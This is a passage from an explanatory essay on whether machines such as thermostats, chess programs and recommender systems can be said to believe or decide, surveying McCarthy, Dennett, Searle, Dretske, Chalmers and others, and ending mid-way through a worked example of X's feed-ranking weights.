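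An ascription can pass the first test and barely pass the second. McCarthy thought ascriptions are most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

McCarthy saw reasons to talk about a program's beliefs even when a complete listing of the program is available. The listing determines what the program will do, but it doesn't show what state the program is in now, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to help. His best example is a time-sharing system, the software that divides one computer among many users. A user complains that the system won't run his program. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, or that he has used up his quota. Someone who barely understands the software can check each of these possibilities, and needs to read the code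 only to find out how the false belief arose.

The legitimacy test depends on what "she believes the room is too cold" implies about a person, and people may disagree about that. If it implies that she feels chilly, no thermostat can pass. McCarthy therefore had to define belief, which he did without mentioning feelings.

### The belief predicate

McCarthy wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. We choose the language of the sentence for our own convenience, and nothing inside the machine has to resemble it. For the same reason, we can describe a dog's beliefs in English.

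Anyone can invent such a predicate for a machine, so McCarthy needed a way to tell good ones from bad. He thought it impossible to write one general formula for belief that would cover every machine. Instead he proposed standards for criticizing a whole set of ascriptions at once:

- The machine believes the more obvious consequences of its other beliefs.
- Its beliefs change in a reasonable way, through inference, observation or messages it receives, and not too quickly.
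- They are as consistent as possible.
- If some of them express goals, the machine tends to do what it believes will achieve those goals.
- If it makes assertions, they are among its beliefs, unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying.
- We sometimes ascribe beliefs about itself, such as that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston.
- We ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for its behaviour and its internal changes.

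McCarthy stated the last of these more exactly. Suppose every belief that *B*₁ ascribes is also ascribed by *B*₂, but not the other way round:

∀*s*,*p* (*B*₁(*s*, *p*) → *B*₂(*s*, *p*))

If *B*₁ accounts for all the state changes and outputs that *B*₂ accounts for, we should prefer *B*₁. We should ascribe no beliefs to a stone that neither changes nor does anything, because a predicate that ascribes none explains the stone just as well.

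The condition about assertions is a default that other evidence can overturn. If a reservation program tells a customer that a flight is full, we start by supposing it believes this. We could instead suppose that it believes there are seats and is lying so that it can sell them to someone else, but then the rest of its behaviour has to fit that goal.

Several predicates might satisfy all these conditions and still give different results. McCarthy proposed that a machine believes *p* when every reasonably good predicate ascribes that belief to it. He expected serious conflicts to be rare, and compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where two solutions almost never both produce sensible messages unless the text is very short.

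### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy applied this to a thermostat, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy thinking. (The philosopher John Searle replied the following year.) In his account, the thermostat can believe "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" or "The room is OK", and its goal is that the room should be OK. In the previous section's numerical example, it believes the room is too cold below 19 °C, too hot above 21 °C and OK in between. When it believes the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message saying so.

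McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. More surprisingly, it has none about whether the heating is on. At 20.3 °C its belief is "The room is OK" whether the heating is on or off. Both are possible because the thermostat sends no message when the room is OK, which leaves the furnace as it was. If the thermostat itself stored the position of the switch, a good belief predicate might have to include a belief about that too.

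The three beliefs meet McCarthy's standards because they come from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. The thermostat doesn't reason, and it need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence we use to state its belief belongs to our language. McCarthy conceded that describing a thermostat this way has only "modest intellectual benefit" for anyone studying one. He found more benefit in considering every possible thermostat, because the same three beliefs describe one that uses a metal strip and one that uses a chip.

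McCarthy held that a thermostat has beliefs because of how it responds to its surroundings, and he denied that complexity was the main requirement. Cars are more complex than thermostats, he noted, but it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. The same may be true of a computer's hardware without a program. Cruise control would presumably give a car a few beliefs about its speed because it works much as a thermostat does, and the complexity of the engine would make no difference.

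### The stuck valve

McCarthy's house had one thermostat upstairs and another downstairs, which controlled the flow of hot water to each area, and a third that controlled when the furnace heated the water. At one point it was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold.

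Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the water, but a valve was stuck. A plumber came once to find the fault and again to replace the valve.

This is weaker evidence that belief talk is useful than it may seem. The first two guesses were wrong, and McCarthy didn't say that asking about mistakes led the plumber to the valve. But the vocabulary was useful for separating faults that need different repairs. A thermostat with a false belief needs a new sensor or a better position on the wall, while one that tries and fails has nothing wrong with it.

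McCarthy also found it useful to describe what the system lacked. It did not know that it couldn't turn off the water, so it could neither report the failure nor adapt to it. The household adapted by switching everything off until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing the same but lacked "the *knowledge* or the *will*". He suggested that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded.

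### What makes an action deliberate

McCarthy also wanted to separate what a machine does deliberately from what happens to it. He proposed calling an output a deliberate action if the machine would have produced a different output had its intentions been different.

That definition depends on what would have happened in a situation that never arose. Changing a machine's intentions might change other things as well, making it impossible to tell which change made the difference. McCarthy therefore determined what would have happened within a simplified theory that treats the relevant quantities as separate. Suppose that in such a theory *u* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), with *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5. If all three quantities are now 1, then *u* is 3, and it is true in the theory that *u* would be 5 if *x* were 2. Even if *y* would also have changed in the real world, the theory holds it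 fixed.

He thought people ordinarily reason this way. One ski instructor says that a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. Another says that the pupil fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. They can agree without imagining an entire alternative world because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate causes.

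Shannon's chess program fits this treatment well because its goals are partly in the weights it gives the pieces, and its information about the position is stored separately. If we reduce the value of a rook from 5 to 1 without changing the position, the program will take the knight, because even the worst reply now leaves it 2 points ahead. If we count the weights as its intentions, declining the knight when a rook was worth 5 was deliberate. A trained network may not store the value of a rook separately, in which case we would first need a theory that separates its goals from its information.

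Under this definition, calling the move deliberate means that it depended on one component of a useful theory, which is more than the selection sense of "decide" requires. A move can be deliberate in this sense without the machine having weighed reasons. McCarthy warned that the concept may seem to vanish if we try to define it by the complete state of the world.

### Dennett on what it takes to believe

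In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) dropped the caution of his 1971 paper about whether the machines really believe anything. He argued that any system whose behaviour we can predict well from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He also explained more fully how to use the stance. You work out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and ascribe them to it. Then you predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

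The method works on people almost all the time, and Dennett said it also works on clams and some machines. In his example, a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that the ensuing play would lose its rook, and it doesn't want that to happen. In a program like Shannon's, the knowledge corresponds to the search and the desire to the value assigned to a rook.

Such a broad definition might cover every object. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay where it is, as the lectern does. Dennett excluded it because the stance gave us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit that.

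McCarthy's rule of economy has the same result for stones, but Dennett's version has more difficulty with lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes "gets tricked" into taking a worse one, so Dennett could protect his water pump by giving the lightning a better and more obvious path. This advice was useful, so lightning has a better claim to such a description than the lectern. Dennett admitted that his examples were a mixture of serious ascriptions, teaching aids and perhaps outright frauds, but he thought that trying to separate the real believers from the rest would be endless or end in an arbitrary ruling.

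### Nozick's Martians

If a lectern doesn't count as a believer because we can predict it without the stance, then a thermostat seems not to count as one for an engineer who knows how it works, even if it does for its owner. The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a version of this problem against Dennett. Suppose Martians were so intelligent that we were as simple to them as thermostats are to us, and they could predict everything on Wall Street by calculating the movements of particles. If they never needed to ascribe beliefs to us, would we be believers only to less intelligent observers?

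Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, yet fail to see that countless other movements, or another broker's voice, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In each case someone wants the shares and orders them, which a list of particles leaves out.

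He then imagined a human and a Martian competing to predict what happens after a telephone call. The human hears Mrs Gardner tell her caller to pick up some wine, and gathers from her side of the call that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including a moment when the driver brakes and avoids a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian without the concepts of belief and desire.

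Dennett concluded that people are free to use the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". He accepted that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no correct answer about what they believe, and that this too would be an objective fact about them.

The reply is strong against the charge that beliefs depend on who is looking, because it shows that behaviour has patterns a physical description can miss. It gives less support to the claim that fitting such a pattern is all there is to believing, since a critic could accept every fact about Wall Street and still think believing requires something more. It is also much more persuasive about stockbrokers than about thermostats. Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the stance,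 and a thermostat has very little behaviour to predict. An engineer who knows the two temperature limits and the position of the switch misses almost nothing by not mentioning its beliefs.

### The thermostat that gradually learns about heat

Dennett called the thermostat about as degenerate an example as anyone could take an interest in, but he used it to show how a machine's states could come to be about something in particular. He began by granting it roughly half a dozen beliefs. It can believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is running or not, and that turning on the boiler is the way to make the room warmer. This was already more generous than McCarthy, who granted his thermostat no belief about whether the heating was on.

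But the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so Dennett replaced these words with letters. It can believe that the *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and that if it wants the *A* to be more *F*, it should do *K*. The same control mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The letters then stand for different things:

| Letter | Heating a room | Filling a tank | Driving a train |
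|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | the room | the tank | the train |
| *F* | hot | full | fast |
| *G* | cold | empty | slow |
| *K* | turn on the boiler | open the inlet | open the throttle |

Nothing inside the mechanism makes one column more correct than another. The thermostat's state is about the boiler only because somebody has connected the two. In terms of McCarthy's comparison with ciphers, the thermostat is like a very short coded message with several good solutions.

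Dennett then improved the device. He gave it an eye that can tell when people in the room are huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He gave it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also had it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

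With each addition, the table becomes harder to fill in. If shivering people, a spoken complaint and a Canadian winter can all produce a state, and that state leads to an order for fuel, it makes no sense to interpret it as being about the speed of a train. If someone installed the improved device in a train, its sensors would register the change and its internal state would change in response, while the original thermostat would carry on as before. Dennett argued that as the additions continue, only one interpretation remains possible in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. At that point we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

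Dennett saw "no magic moment" in the series from thermostats to people at which a mere mechanism starts to represent the world. A thermostat has a minimal representation of its surroundings, a household robot would have a richer one, and a person has a richer one still. This gives little support for using thermostats to belittle more complicated machines. He held that the differences are of degree, but so large that understanding a simple intentional system tells us very little about the internal organization of a complex one.

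### What makes an ascription true

By 1981 Dennett held that a system believes *p* if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour attributes that belief to it. On this view, the system's internal workings matter because only certain kinds of mechanism could behave in that way. McCarthy looked at the mechanism more directly. His predicate assigns beliefs to a machine's internal states, and a good predicate has to make sense of changes in those states as well as the machine's outputs. He thought definitions based on behaviour were too weak, partly because one mental quality can stop another from showing in behaviour, as when a person thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

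The two accounts could therefore differ on machines that make the same moves. Suppose two chess programs both decline to capture a knight. One searches the replies and finds that it would lose its rook, while the other has a trained network that gives the capture a low score. If an opponent predicts both programs best by supposing that they know about the rook, both have that knowledge on Dennett's account. On McCarthy's, we have reason to look inside the second program for a state that carries the information, and to withdraw the ascription if a simpler one explains the program just as well.

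McCarthy explained some of his disagreements with Dennett in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), which he wrote before the lecture appeared in print. He suggested that Dennett's justification for concepts such as belief might be "overly pragmatist", and he wanted more analysis of how beliefs are physically represented. He also doubted that a system must have goals before it can have beliefs. He compared Dennett, who asked for a complete set of beliefs and desires in order to persuade sceptics, to someone who starts the number system at 2 to convince people that numbers make sense, and he placed the thermostat at level 1, or perhaps 2.

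McCarthy attributed fewer beliefs to chess programs than Dennett did. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he argued that their beliefs are almost all about particular positions rather than chess in general. No program of the time could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn on a certain square and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. He believed this explained many of the programs' weaknesses. Both men could accept that a program knows it would lose its rook, because that is a fact about one position. McCarthy would not have inferred that it also believes rooks are worth more than knights, even if it always plays as if they were.

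Neither account requires a believer to be conscious. In 1971 Dennett wrote that his concept of an intentional system leaves aside consciousness, among other things, and he thought it much easier to decide whether a machine is such a system than whether it is conscious. None of McCarthy's standards for belief refers to experience. If either of them is right, "the thermostat believes the room is too cold" can be literally true even if the thermostat feels nothing.

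McCarthy included consciousness among the qualities we might ascribe to a machine, but he explained it through belief. On his account, being aware of something meant believing certain sentences, and being self-conscious meant believing sentences about oneself. He described several levels of self-consciousness, beginning with a machine that can constantly observe or control things like the positions of its joints. At the highest level, the machine applies words like "believes" and "wants" to itself, remembers its past and imagines possible futures. A robot might do all of this, and we could still ask whether it has any subjective experience.

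## Objections from Searle, Bennett, Dretske and others, 1976 to 1996

Three years before McCarthy published his theory of belief, two computer scientists urged their colleagues to be more careful with mental terms. Joseph Weizenbaum worried about the work people would hand over to machines that decide, and Drew McDermott worried about programmers misleading themselves. Later, philosophers mostly attacked the idea that a thermostat believes anything.

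### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions, and was dismayed that people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers can decide but denied that they can choose. He used "decide" to mean calculation, which a programmer can specify. He held that choosing takes judgement, and he thought judgement about human affairs comes from having lived a human life, which a computer hasn't done. He concluded that people ought not to give computers tasks such as judging court cases, even if a program might sometimes reach the right answer.

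Weizenbaum objected to machines deciding in the authority sense, not in the selection sense. His distinction between "decide" and "choose" is also a stipulation, because ordinary English doesn't consistently separate the two verbs. Shannon wrote that his machine chooses its move, and people say that someone "decided" to leave a marriage after months of agonizing.

Weizenbaum reported that McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". If McCarthy was right, a program could judge on at least as good a basis as a person does. But a court may still owe the defendant a judge who can answer for the sentence, even if the program's sentences were better on average. This concern does not apply to a thermostat, because nobody has a right to have a person control the heating.

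### A routine called UNDERSTAND

Programmers can name the parts of a program as they like, and some AI researchers used names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called these "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase for one of her fallacies about AI (*wishful mnemonics*, blog post, 2023).

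The remedy works because renaming a routine doesn't change what the program does. If Stockfish's developers renamed its evaluation function G0034, the engine would play the same moves and its scores would forecast results just as well. Saying that Stockfish "evaluates" positions, in the scoring sense, means only that it gives them scores that forecast results. Calling a routine JUDGE_CRUELTY would need much more justification, because somebody would have to show that the program considers things cruel and doesn't just return a number.

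McDermott's examples included GPS, a puzzle-solving program whose full name was "General Problem Solver". He thought "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more accurate, though he remarked that "GPS" had since become a colourless term. A misleading name can evidently lose its original associations, as "memory" did. At the end of the paper, McDermott softened his criticism a little, saying he trusted that a close look at other fields would reveal equally serious failings.

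McCarthy could accept all of this, because in his theory whether a machine can be said to have a belief depends on what the machine does and how its states change, not on the names its programmer chose.

### If thermostats have beliefs

John Searle thought that McCarthy's theory itself was mistaken. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but by using the rules to match shapes, he hands out characters that people outside take for a native speaker's answers to questions about a story. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the story. Searle argued that running a program therefore cannot be enough for understanding.

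Some of his critics replied that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. He added that if input, output and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand things too. Here he turned to McCarthy's thermostat:

1. A science of the mind has to explain what distinguishes things that have minds from things that don't.
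2. If a thermostat has beliefs in the sense in which people do, then so do most of the other machines in the room, including the telephone and the light switch.
3. In that case having beliefs doesn't distinguish minds from anything, and the science cannot explain what it set out to explain.

Searle said he was asserting, not arguing, that thermostats have no beliefs. He counted this among the facts from which the study of the mind starts, so he held that any theory denying it is false. He asked readers to think for one minute about what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have beliefs that could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. In a later passage, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, he called McCarthy's remark his favourite exaggerated claim for the computer and said he admired McCarthy's courage.

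McCarthy replied in a draft, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He rejected the second step, denying that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only where that is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, you can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", so that it turns off the furnace. He also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with empty sets and single objects, but a number system should include 0 and 1.

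The candle shows that belief talk is useful, which Searle had already granted. He explained that people say an automatic door "knows when to open" because our tools extend our purposes, and he thought such remarks prove nothing about the door. The comparison with 0 and 1 is a better reply because it challenges the first step. Biologists count bacteria as living things and can still explain what is unusual about elephants. A science of the mind could likewise treat the thermostat as a limiting case of belief and look for what is special about people in their language or self-knowledge. It would then have to stop treating belief as the mark of a mind, which Searle was not willing to do.

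### As-if intentionality

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle explained this way of talking about machines by distinguishing intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality. A thirsty man's desire for water has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about water whatever anyone else thinks. A French sentence that means "I am thirsty" has only derived intentionality, because its meaning depends on how people use it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle held that the meaning of words is grounded in the more basic intentionality of the mind. Someone who says "My lawn is thirsty" is describing as-if intentionality, because the lawn looks as if it wanted water but wants nothing. Searle did not consider as-if intentionality a kind of intentionality.

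On this view, a thermostat that "thinks the room is cold" is like the lawn. A chess engine's score is more like the French sentence, since +1.5 is about White's advantage only because people read it that way. Searle's objection therefore applies even to the scoring sense of "evaluate". He can accept that the engine produces the number and that the number is accurate, but he would deny that it is a score of anything to the engine. He had made the same point about "information processing" in 1980, arguing that computers don't do it if the phrase implies intentionality, and that if it doesn't, thermostats do it but so do stomachs and hurricanes.

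Searle argued that anyone who gives up the distinction between having a mind and merely behaving as if one did will have to ascribe a mind to everything, because even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom. Dennett and McCarthy can answer that ascribing a desire to the water doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict.

Dennett (1993) gave his other reply in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He supposed that scientists find one state in a spider's nervous system that represents where a fly is in the web, and two others that represent the best and second-best routes to it. Searle held that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. He also thought a creature is either conscious or not, with nothing in between, and admitted he had no idea whether fleas or crabs are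 conscious. On Searle's view, then, the scientists might describe the spider's states in perfect detail without knowing whether they were really about the fly.

This is awkward for Searle, but he could tell the scientists to treat their description as a metaphor until someone finds out whether spiders are conscious. If he is right, "the thermostat decided" can be literally true in the deliberation sense only if the thermostat is capable of consciousness. Deliberation by something that could never be conscious would be impossible, even if a sentence describing it sounds coherent.

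### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett was on Dennett's side but wanted stricter rules for using intentional concepts such as belief and want. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asked why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and wants when chemistry offers a deeper and potentially more precise explanation. One reason is that we often don't know the chemistry, but he thought a better one is that beliefs and wants can unite episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He held that intentional concepts are legitimate only when they do this, a requirement he called the unity condition.

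Bennett imagined a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal may respond to a smell or a sound, and it may run, swim or climb. These situations have in common only that the animal can get food in them, or that they resemble ones where it can, and the movements have in common only that they tend to get it food. We can also predict that the animal will go after a rabbit "somehow", even if we don't know how it will do so.

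An ordinary thermostat fails Bennett's test, because "below 19, switch on; above 21, switch off" covers everything it does. McCarthy could reply that the belief that the room is too cold describes what thermostats with a metal strip and thermostats with a chip have in common. But "the reading is below the lower limit" describes that too, and Bennett was asking about the varied behaviour of a single thing. Dennett's enriched thermostat, which might order fuel after receiving a complaint or information that it was in Winnipeg, would do much better.

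Bennett's approach also raises a problem about McCarthy's candle, because it is unclear whether the thermostat wrongly believes that the room is too hot or rightly believes that its own sensor is too hot. Bennett discussed an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes catches a piece of bark. If the animal has other ways of catching flies but ignores bark on every other occasion, we have evidence that it wanted a fly and made a mistake. A thermostat has no other way of responding to the room's temperature, so we have no similar evidence for choosing between the two beliefs.

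A chess engine might save its rook in fifty different games, blocking a bishop's line in one, moving its king away from a knight's fork in another, and giving check to gain time in a third. No arrangement of pieces or direction of movement is common to all fifty games, but in each one the rook was in danger and the move saved it. The engine clearly meets the unity condition if the alternative is a description of the circuits.

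The result is less clear if the alternative explanation is the program. "Play the move whose worst outcome has the highest score" covers all fifty games, and any in which the engine gives up the rook for something better. That rule is in a sense a single mechanism, but unlike the thermostat's rule, it refers to the outcomes of possible moves. Saying that the engine wanted to keep its rook may therefore just be a less exact way of stating it. So Shannon's program seems to pass, though not as easily as Bennett's animal. A trained network that plays without search is harder to judge, because nobody has a short rule to compare with the intentional explanation. Using that explanation only because we lack another would repeat the argument from ignorance.

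Bennett added that the pattern must not be an accident. If we have seen an animal run and swim for food, we need a reason to expect that it will also dig for it. He thought evolution or learning could supply that reason. He set aside special creation, though he conceded that one form of it would also supply one. A chess program written to win games is presumably an example of that form.

### Stich on mistakes

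Predictions from Dennett's intentional stance assume that the system is rational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a 1981 paper reprinted in his collected papers, Stich (2011) objected that people are not ideally rational. An ideally rational believer would accept every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the theory can't account for someone who makes a mistake in arithmetic. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives you two cents too little in change, you assume that he isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat you.

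An ideally rational chess player who knew the rules would know the true value of every position. No engine in 1971 came close, and no opponent could have worked out what such a player would do. When people predict a chess program's move by asking which move is best, they mean the best move a decent player could find.

Stich found two answers in Dennett's writings. The first was that when a system makes mistakes, we give up the intentional stance and turn to the system's design. Dennett had compared allowing for error in a theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. Stich thought this first answer was plainly wrong about people, since we still talk about the boy's beliefs after he gets the change wrong. The second was to start with an ideally rational system and specify its limitations by listing which inferences it actually makes.

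The second answer suits Shannon's program very well. If it searches three moves ahead, we can say that it knows about any loss it can't avoid within three moves, but not about a loss on the fourth. It is much harder to say which consequences a trained network takes into account.

Stich preferred to do without ideal rationality. He thought that we ascribe beliefs by comparing others with ourselves. On his account, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely, "It is raining." We can therefore easily ascribe beliefs to someone who makes mistakes that we might make ourselves, but not to someone whose mistakes are very strange. Chess programs make some strange mistakes, and an example is what programmers call the horizon effect. A program that is bound to lose a rook may give away one pawn and then another,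 because each sacrifice delays the loss until just after the last move it examines. A person watching might find it hard to say whether the program believes that the rook is safe.

This objection applies to the deliberation sense of "decide", because it concerns what a system infers from what it knows. We can still say that the program selected a move or scored a position. Stich also used against Dennett his own admission that we would have to think again about some "people" if they turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled remotely. Their behaviour would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before, so Stich concluded that our ordinary concept of belief, at least where moral responsibility is concerned, requires more than predictability.

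### Who gave the thermostat its job

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, looked for that extra requirement in how a system comes to behave as it does. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he accepted that a thermostat contains a state that indicates the temperature and turns on the heating. In many thermostats this state is the bending of a metal strip, which closes a switch. If the heating came on at six o'clock because the room had cooled and the strip had bent, Dretske called the cooling the triggering cause. He called the wiring the structuring cause, because it explains why the bent strip turns on a boiler instead of ringing a bell. Somebody connected the strip to a boiler, knowing that it would bend when the room was cold.

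The strip's connection with temperature helps to explain the wiring, but only through what the installer knew and wanted. People gave the strip its job, so Dretske denied that the thermostat turns on the heating for a reason of its own, even though the strip's bending both indicates that the room is cold and turns on the heating.

Learning can change this. Suppose a young bird eats an orange butterfly, gets sick, and from then on turns away when it sees one. The visual state that now makes it turn away had no such effect before the meal. It gained that effect because it indicated a kind of butterfly that makes the bird sick, and nobody had to know this and rewire the bird. What the state indicates explains what it now does, which is how Dretske thinks a belief can be a reason for acting. Like Stich's objection, Dretske's concerns the deliberation sense. A thermostat can still select an output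 even if somebody else gave it that job.

On this account, a thermostat that learns when its owners like the house to be warm has a slightly better claim to having reasons than one with a fixed program. The contrast is greater in chess. Shannon's program values a rook at 5 because Shannon set that value, while AlphaZero's network came to rate some positions highly because games from similar positions had ended in wins. Someone could object that engineers gave AlphaZero its job indirectly by choosing to reward winning, but the bird didn't choose to dislike being sick either.

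Dretske's account has a stranger consequence for software. Suppose a manufacturer copies everything that one thermostat has learned into a thousand new ones. They will all behave the same way, so Dennett would have no grounds for treating them differently. On Dretske's account, only the original seems to have acquired its reasons by learning, unless a copy can inherit them. Bennett held that either learning or evolution can support an intentional explanation, whereas Dretske thought that evolution explains why there are birds with a certain instinct, but not why a particular bird's internal states have the effects they do.

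### Chalmers on what it is like to be a thermostat

Hardly anyone in these disputes had suggested that a thermostat might feel something. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers asked what it might be like to be a thermostat, and did not think the answer was obviously "nothing". He was exploring the idea that wherever a physical system carries information, there is also experience with a corresponding structure. His thermostat has three relevant states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If the idea is right, it would have three very simple experiences, which he compared to ours of black, white and grey, but no thoughts about them and no sense of itself.

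Chalmers offered this as speculation, but he gave reasons for not dismissing it. If we go from people to mice, then to slugs, simple networks and finally thermostats, it is hard to say where experience would disappear. Knowing exactly how a thermostat works and finding no consciousness inside it doesn't settle the question, because we don't find consciousness by looking inside a brain either.

The series from people to thermostats is weak evidence by itself. A lamp on a dimmer can fade with no obvious moment when it goes out, and still be off at the end. The idea about information is also very permissive, since a light switch carries information too. But Chalmers's remark about brains is harder to answer. A complete account of how a thermostat works would show that it lacks experience only if we also had a theory of which mechanisms produce experience, and philosophers and scientists do not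 agree on one.

People who assume that a thermostat feels nothing may well be right, but they don't know it in the way they know facts they can observe about it. This uncertainty does little to weaken the permissive argument, because its first premise is about what speakers imply. A woman who says that her thermostat decided to turn on the heating doesn't imply that it has experiences, even if it has some. On Chalmers's hypothesis, it would have them because it carries information, whatever verb she used.

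The deflating argument is more vulnerable because it assumes that thermostats have no experience and concludes that language models have none either. If nobody has established that assumption, the comparison cannot establish the conclusion. The argument's claim about deliberation is unaffected, since a thermostat that experienced something like grey would still not be weighing reasons.

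## Recommender systems and automated decisions about people, from the 1990s

From the 1990s, companies and governments increasingly used software to select what people read, rate them as borrowers and write to them about their taxes. People said this software "decided" things, as they had said of thermostats and chess engines, and in court a lot of money could depend on whether it really did.

GroupLens, an early recommender from 1994, helped readers of the discussion network Usenet find messages worth reading. Readers rated messages from 1 to 5. GroupLens predicted how you would rate a new message from the ratings of people who had agreed with you in the past. Anyone who said "it thinks you'll like this" was reporting a prediction of your opinion, and you could prove it wrong by giving the message a 1. The large platforms now mostly predict people's behavior rather than their opinions, so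 "it thinks you'll like this" is harder to defend.

### From thousands of posts to one screen

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. The company, now called X, has since replaced that system. It released code for the new one on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and on 13 August it added the weights it was using, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report whose title means that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like. In the notes that X (2026) issued with an intermediate release in May, the "For You" feed comes together like this:

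1. **Gather.** One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of the site. It turns the user's history into a list of numbers, turns each post into a list of the same length, and picks the posts whose lists best match the user's.
2. **Filter.** The system drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.
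3. **Predict.** A transformer that X adapted from the language model Grok-1 takes the user's recent activity and estimates, for each post, the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it, and so on.
4. **Weight.** The system multiplies each chance by a fixed weight and adds up the results: score = Σ *wᵢ* × *P*(action *i*). Actions such as blocking the author have negative weights.
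5. **Adjust and sort.** It lowers some scores, for example when one author has several posts in the running, and puts the posts in order.
6. **Filter again and show.** It removes spam and violent material from the winners and sends the rest to the user's screen.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, gives figures for this. The system takes in a few thousand posts, makes about sixty predictions for each, keeps 50 after sorting, and shows 35. It keeps the extra 15 because the last filter will remove some.

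X designed its prediction network to score each post based only on the user and that post, which lets the system store and reuse scores. Someone who refreshes the feed within three minutes may get posts from the same scored pool. A sorting routine, not the network, compares the posts afterwards by checking which score is larger. Shannon's chess program also compared numbers at the end, but it produced each number by working out what the opponent might do next, whereas X's network makes a single forecast about one person's reaction to one post.

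### A worked example

The weights have changed several times. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who read the first version as making a reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half a retweet. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, Twitter's engineers then explained that those weights dated from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive, and replaced them. The website *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives the later values as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

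Suppose that the system has two posts to rank for you, and ignore every action except likes and replies. It estimates a 10 percent chance that you will like post A and a 1 percent chance that you will reply to it. For post B, the chances are 20 percent and 0.1 percent. With the 2023 weights:

- post A: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185
- post B: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 13.5 = 0.10 + 0.0135 = 0.1135

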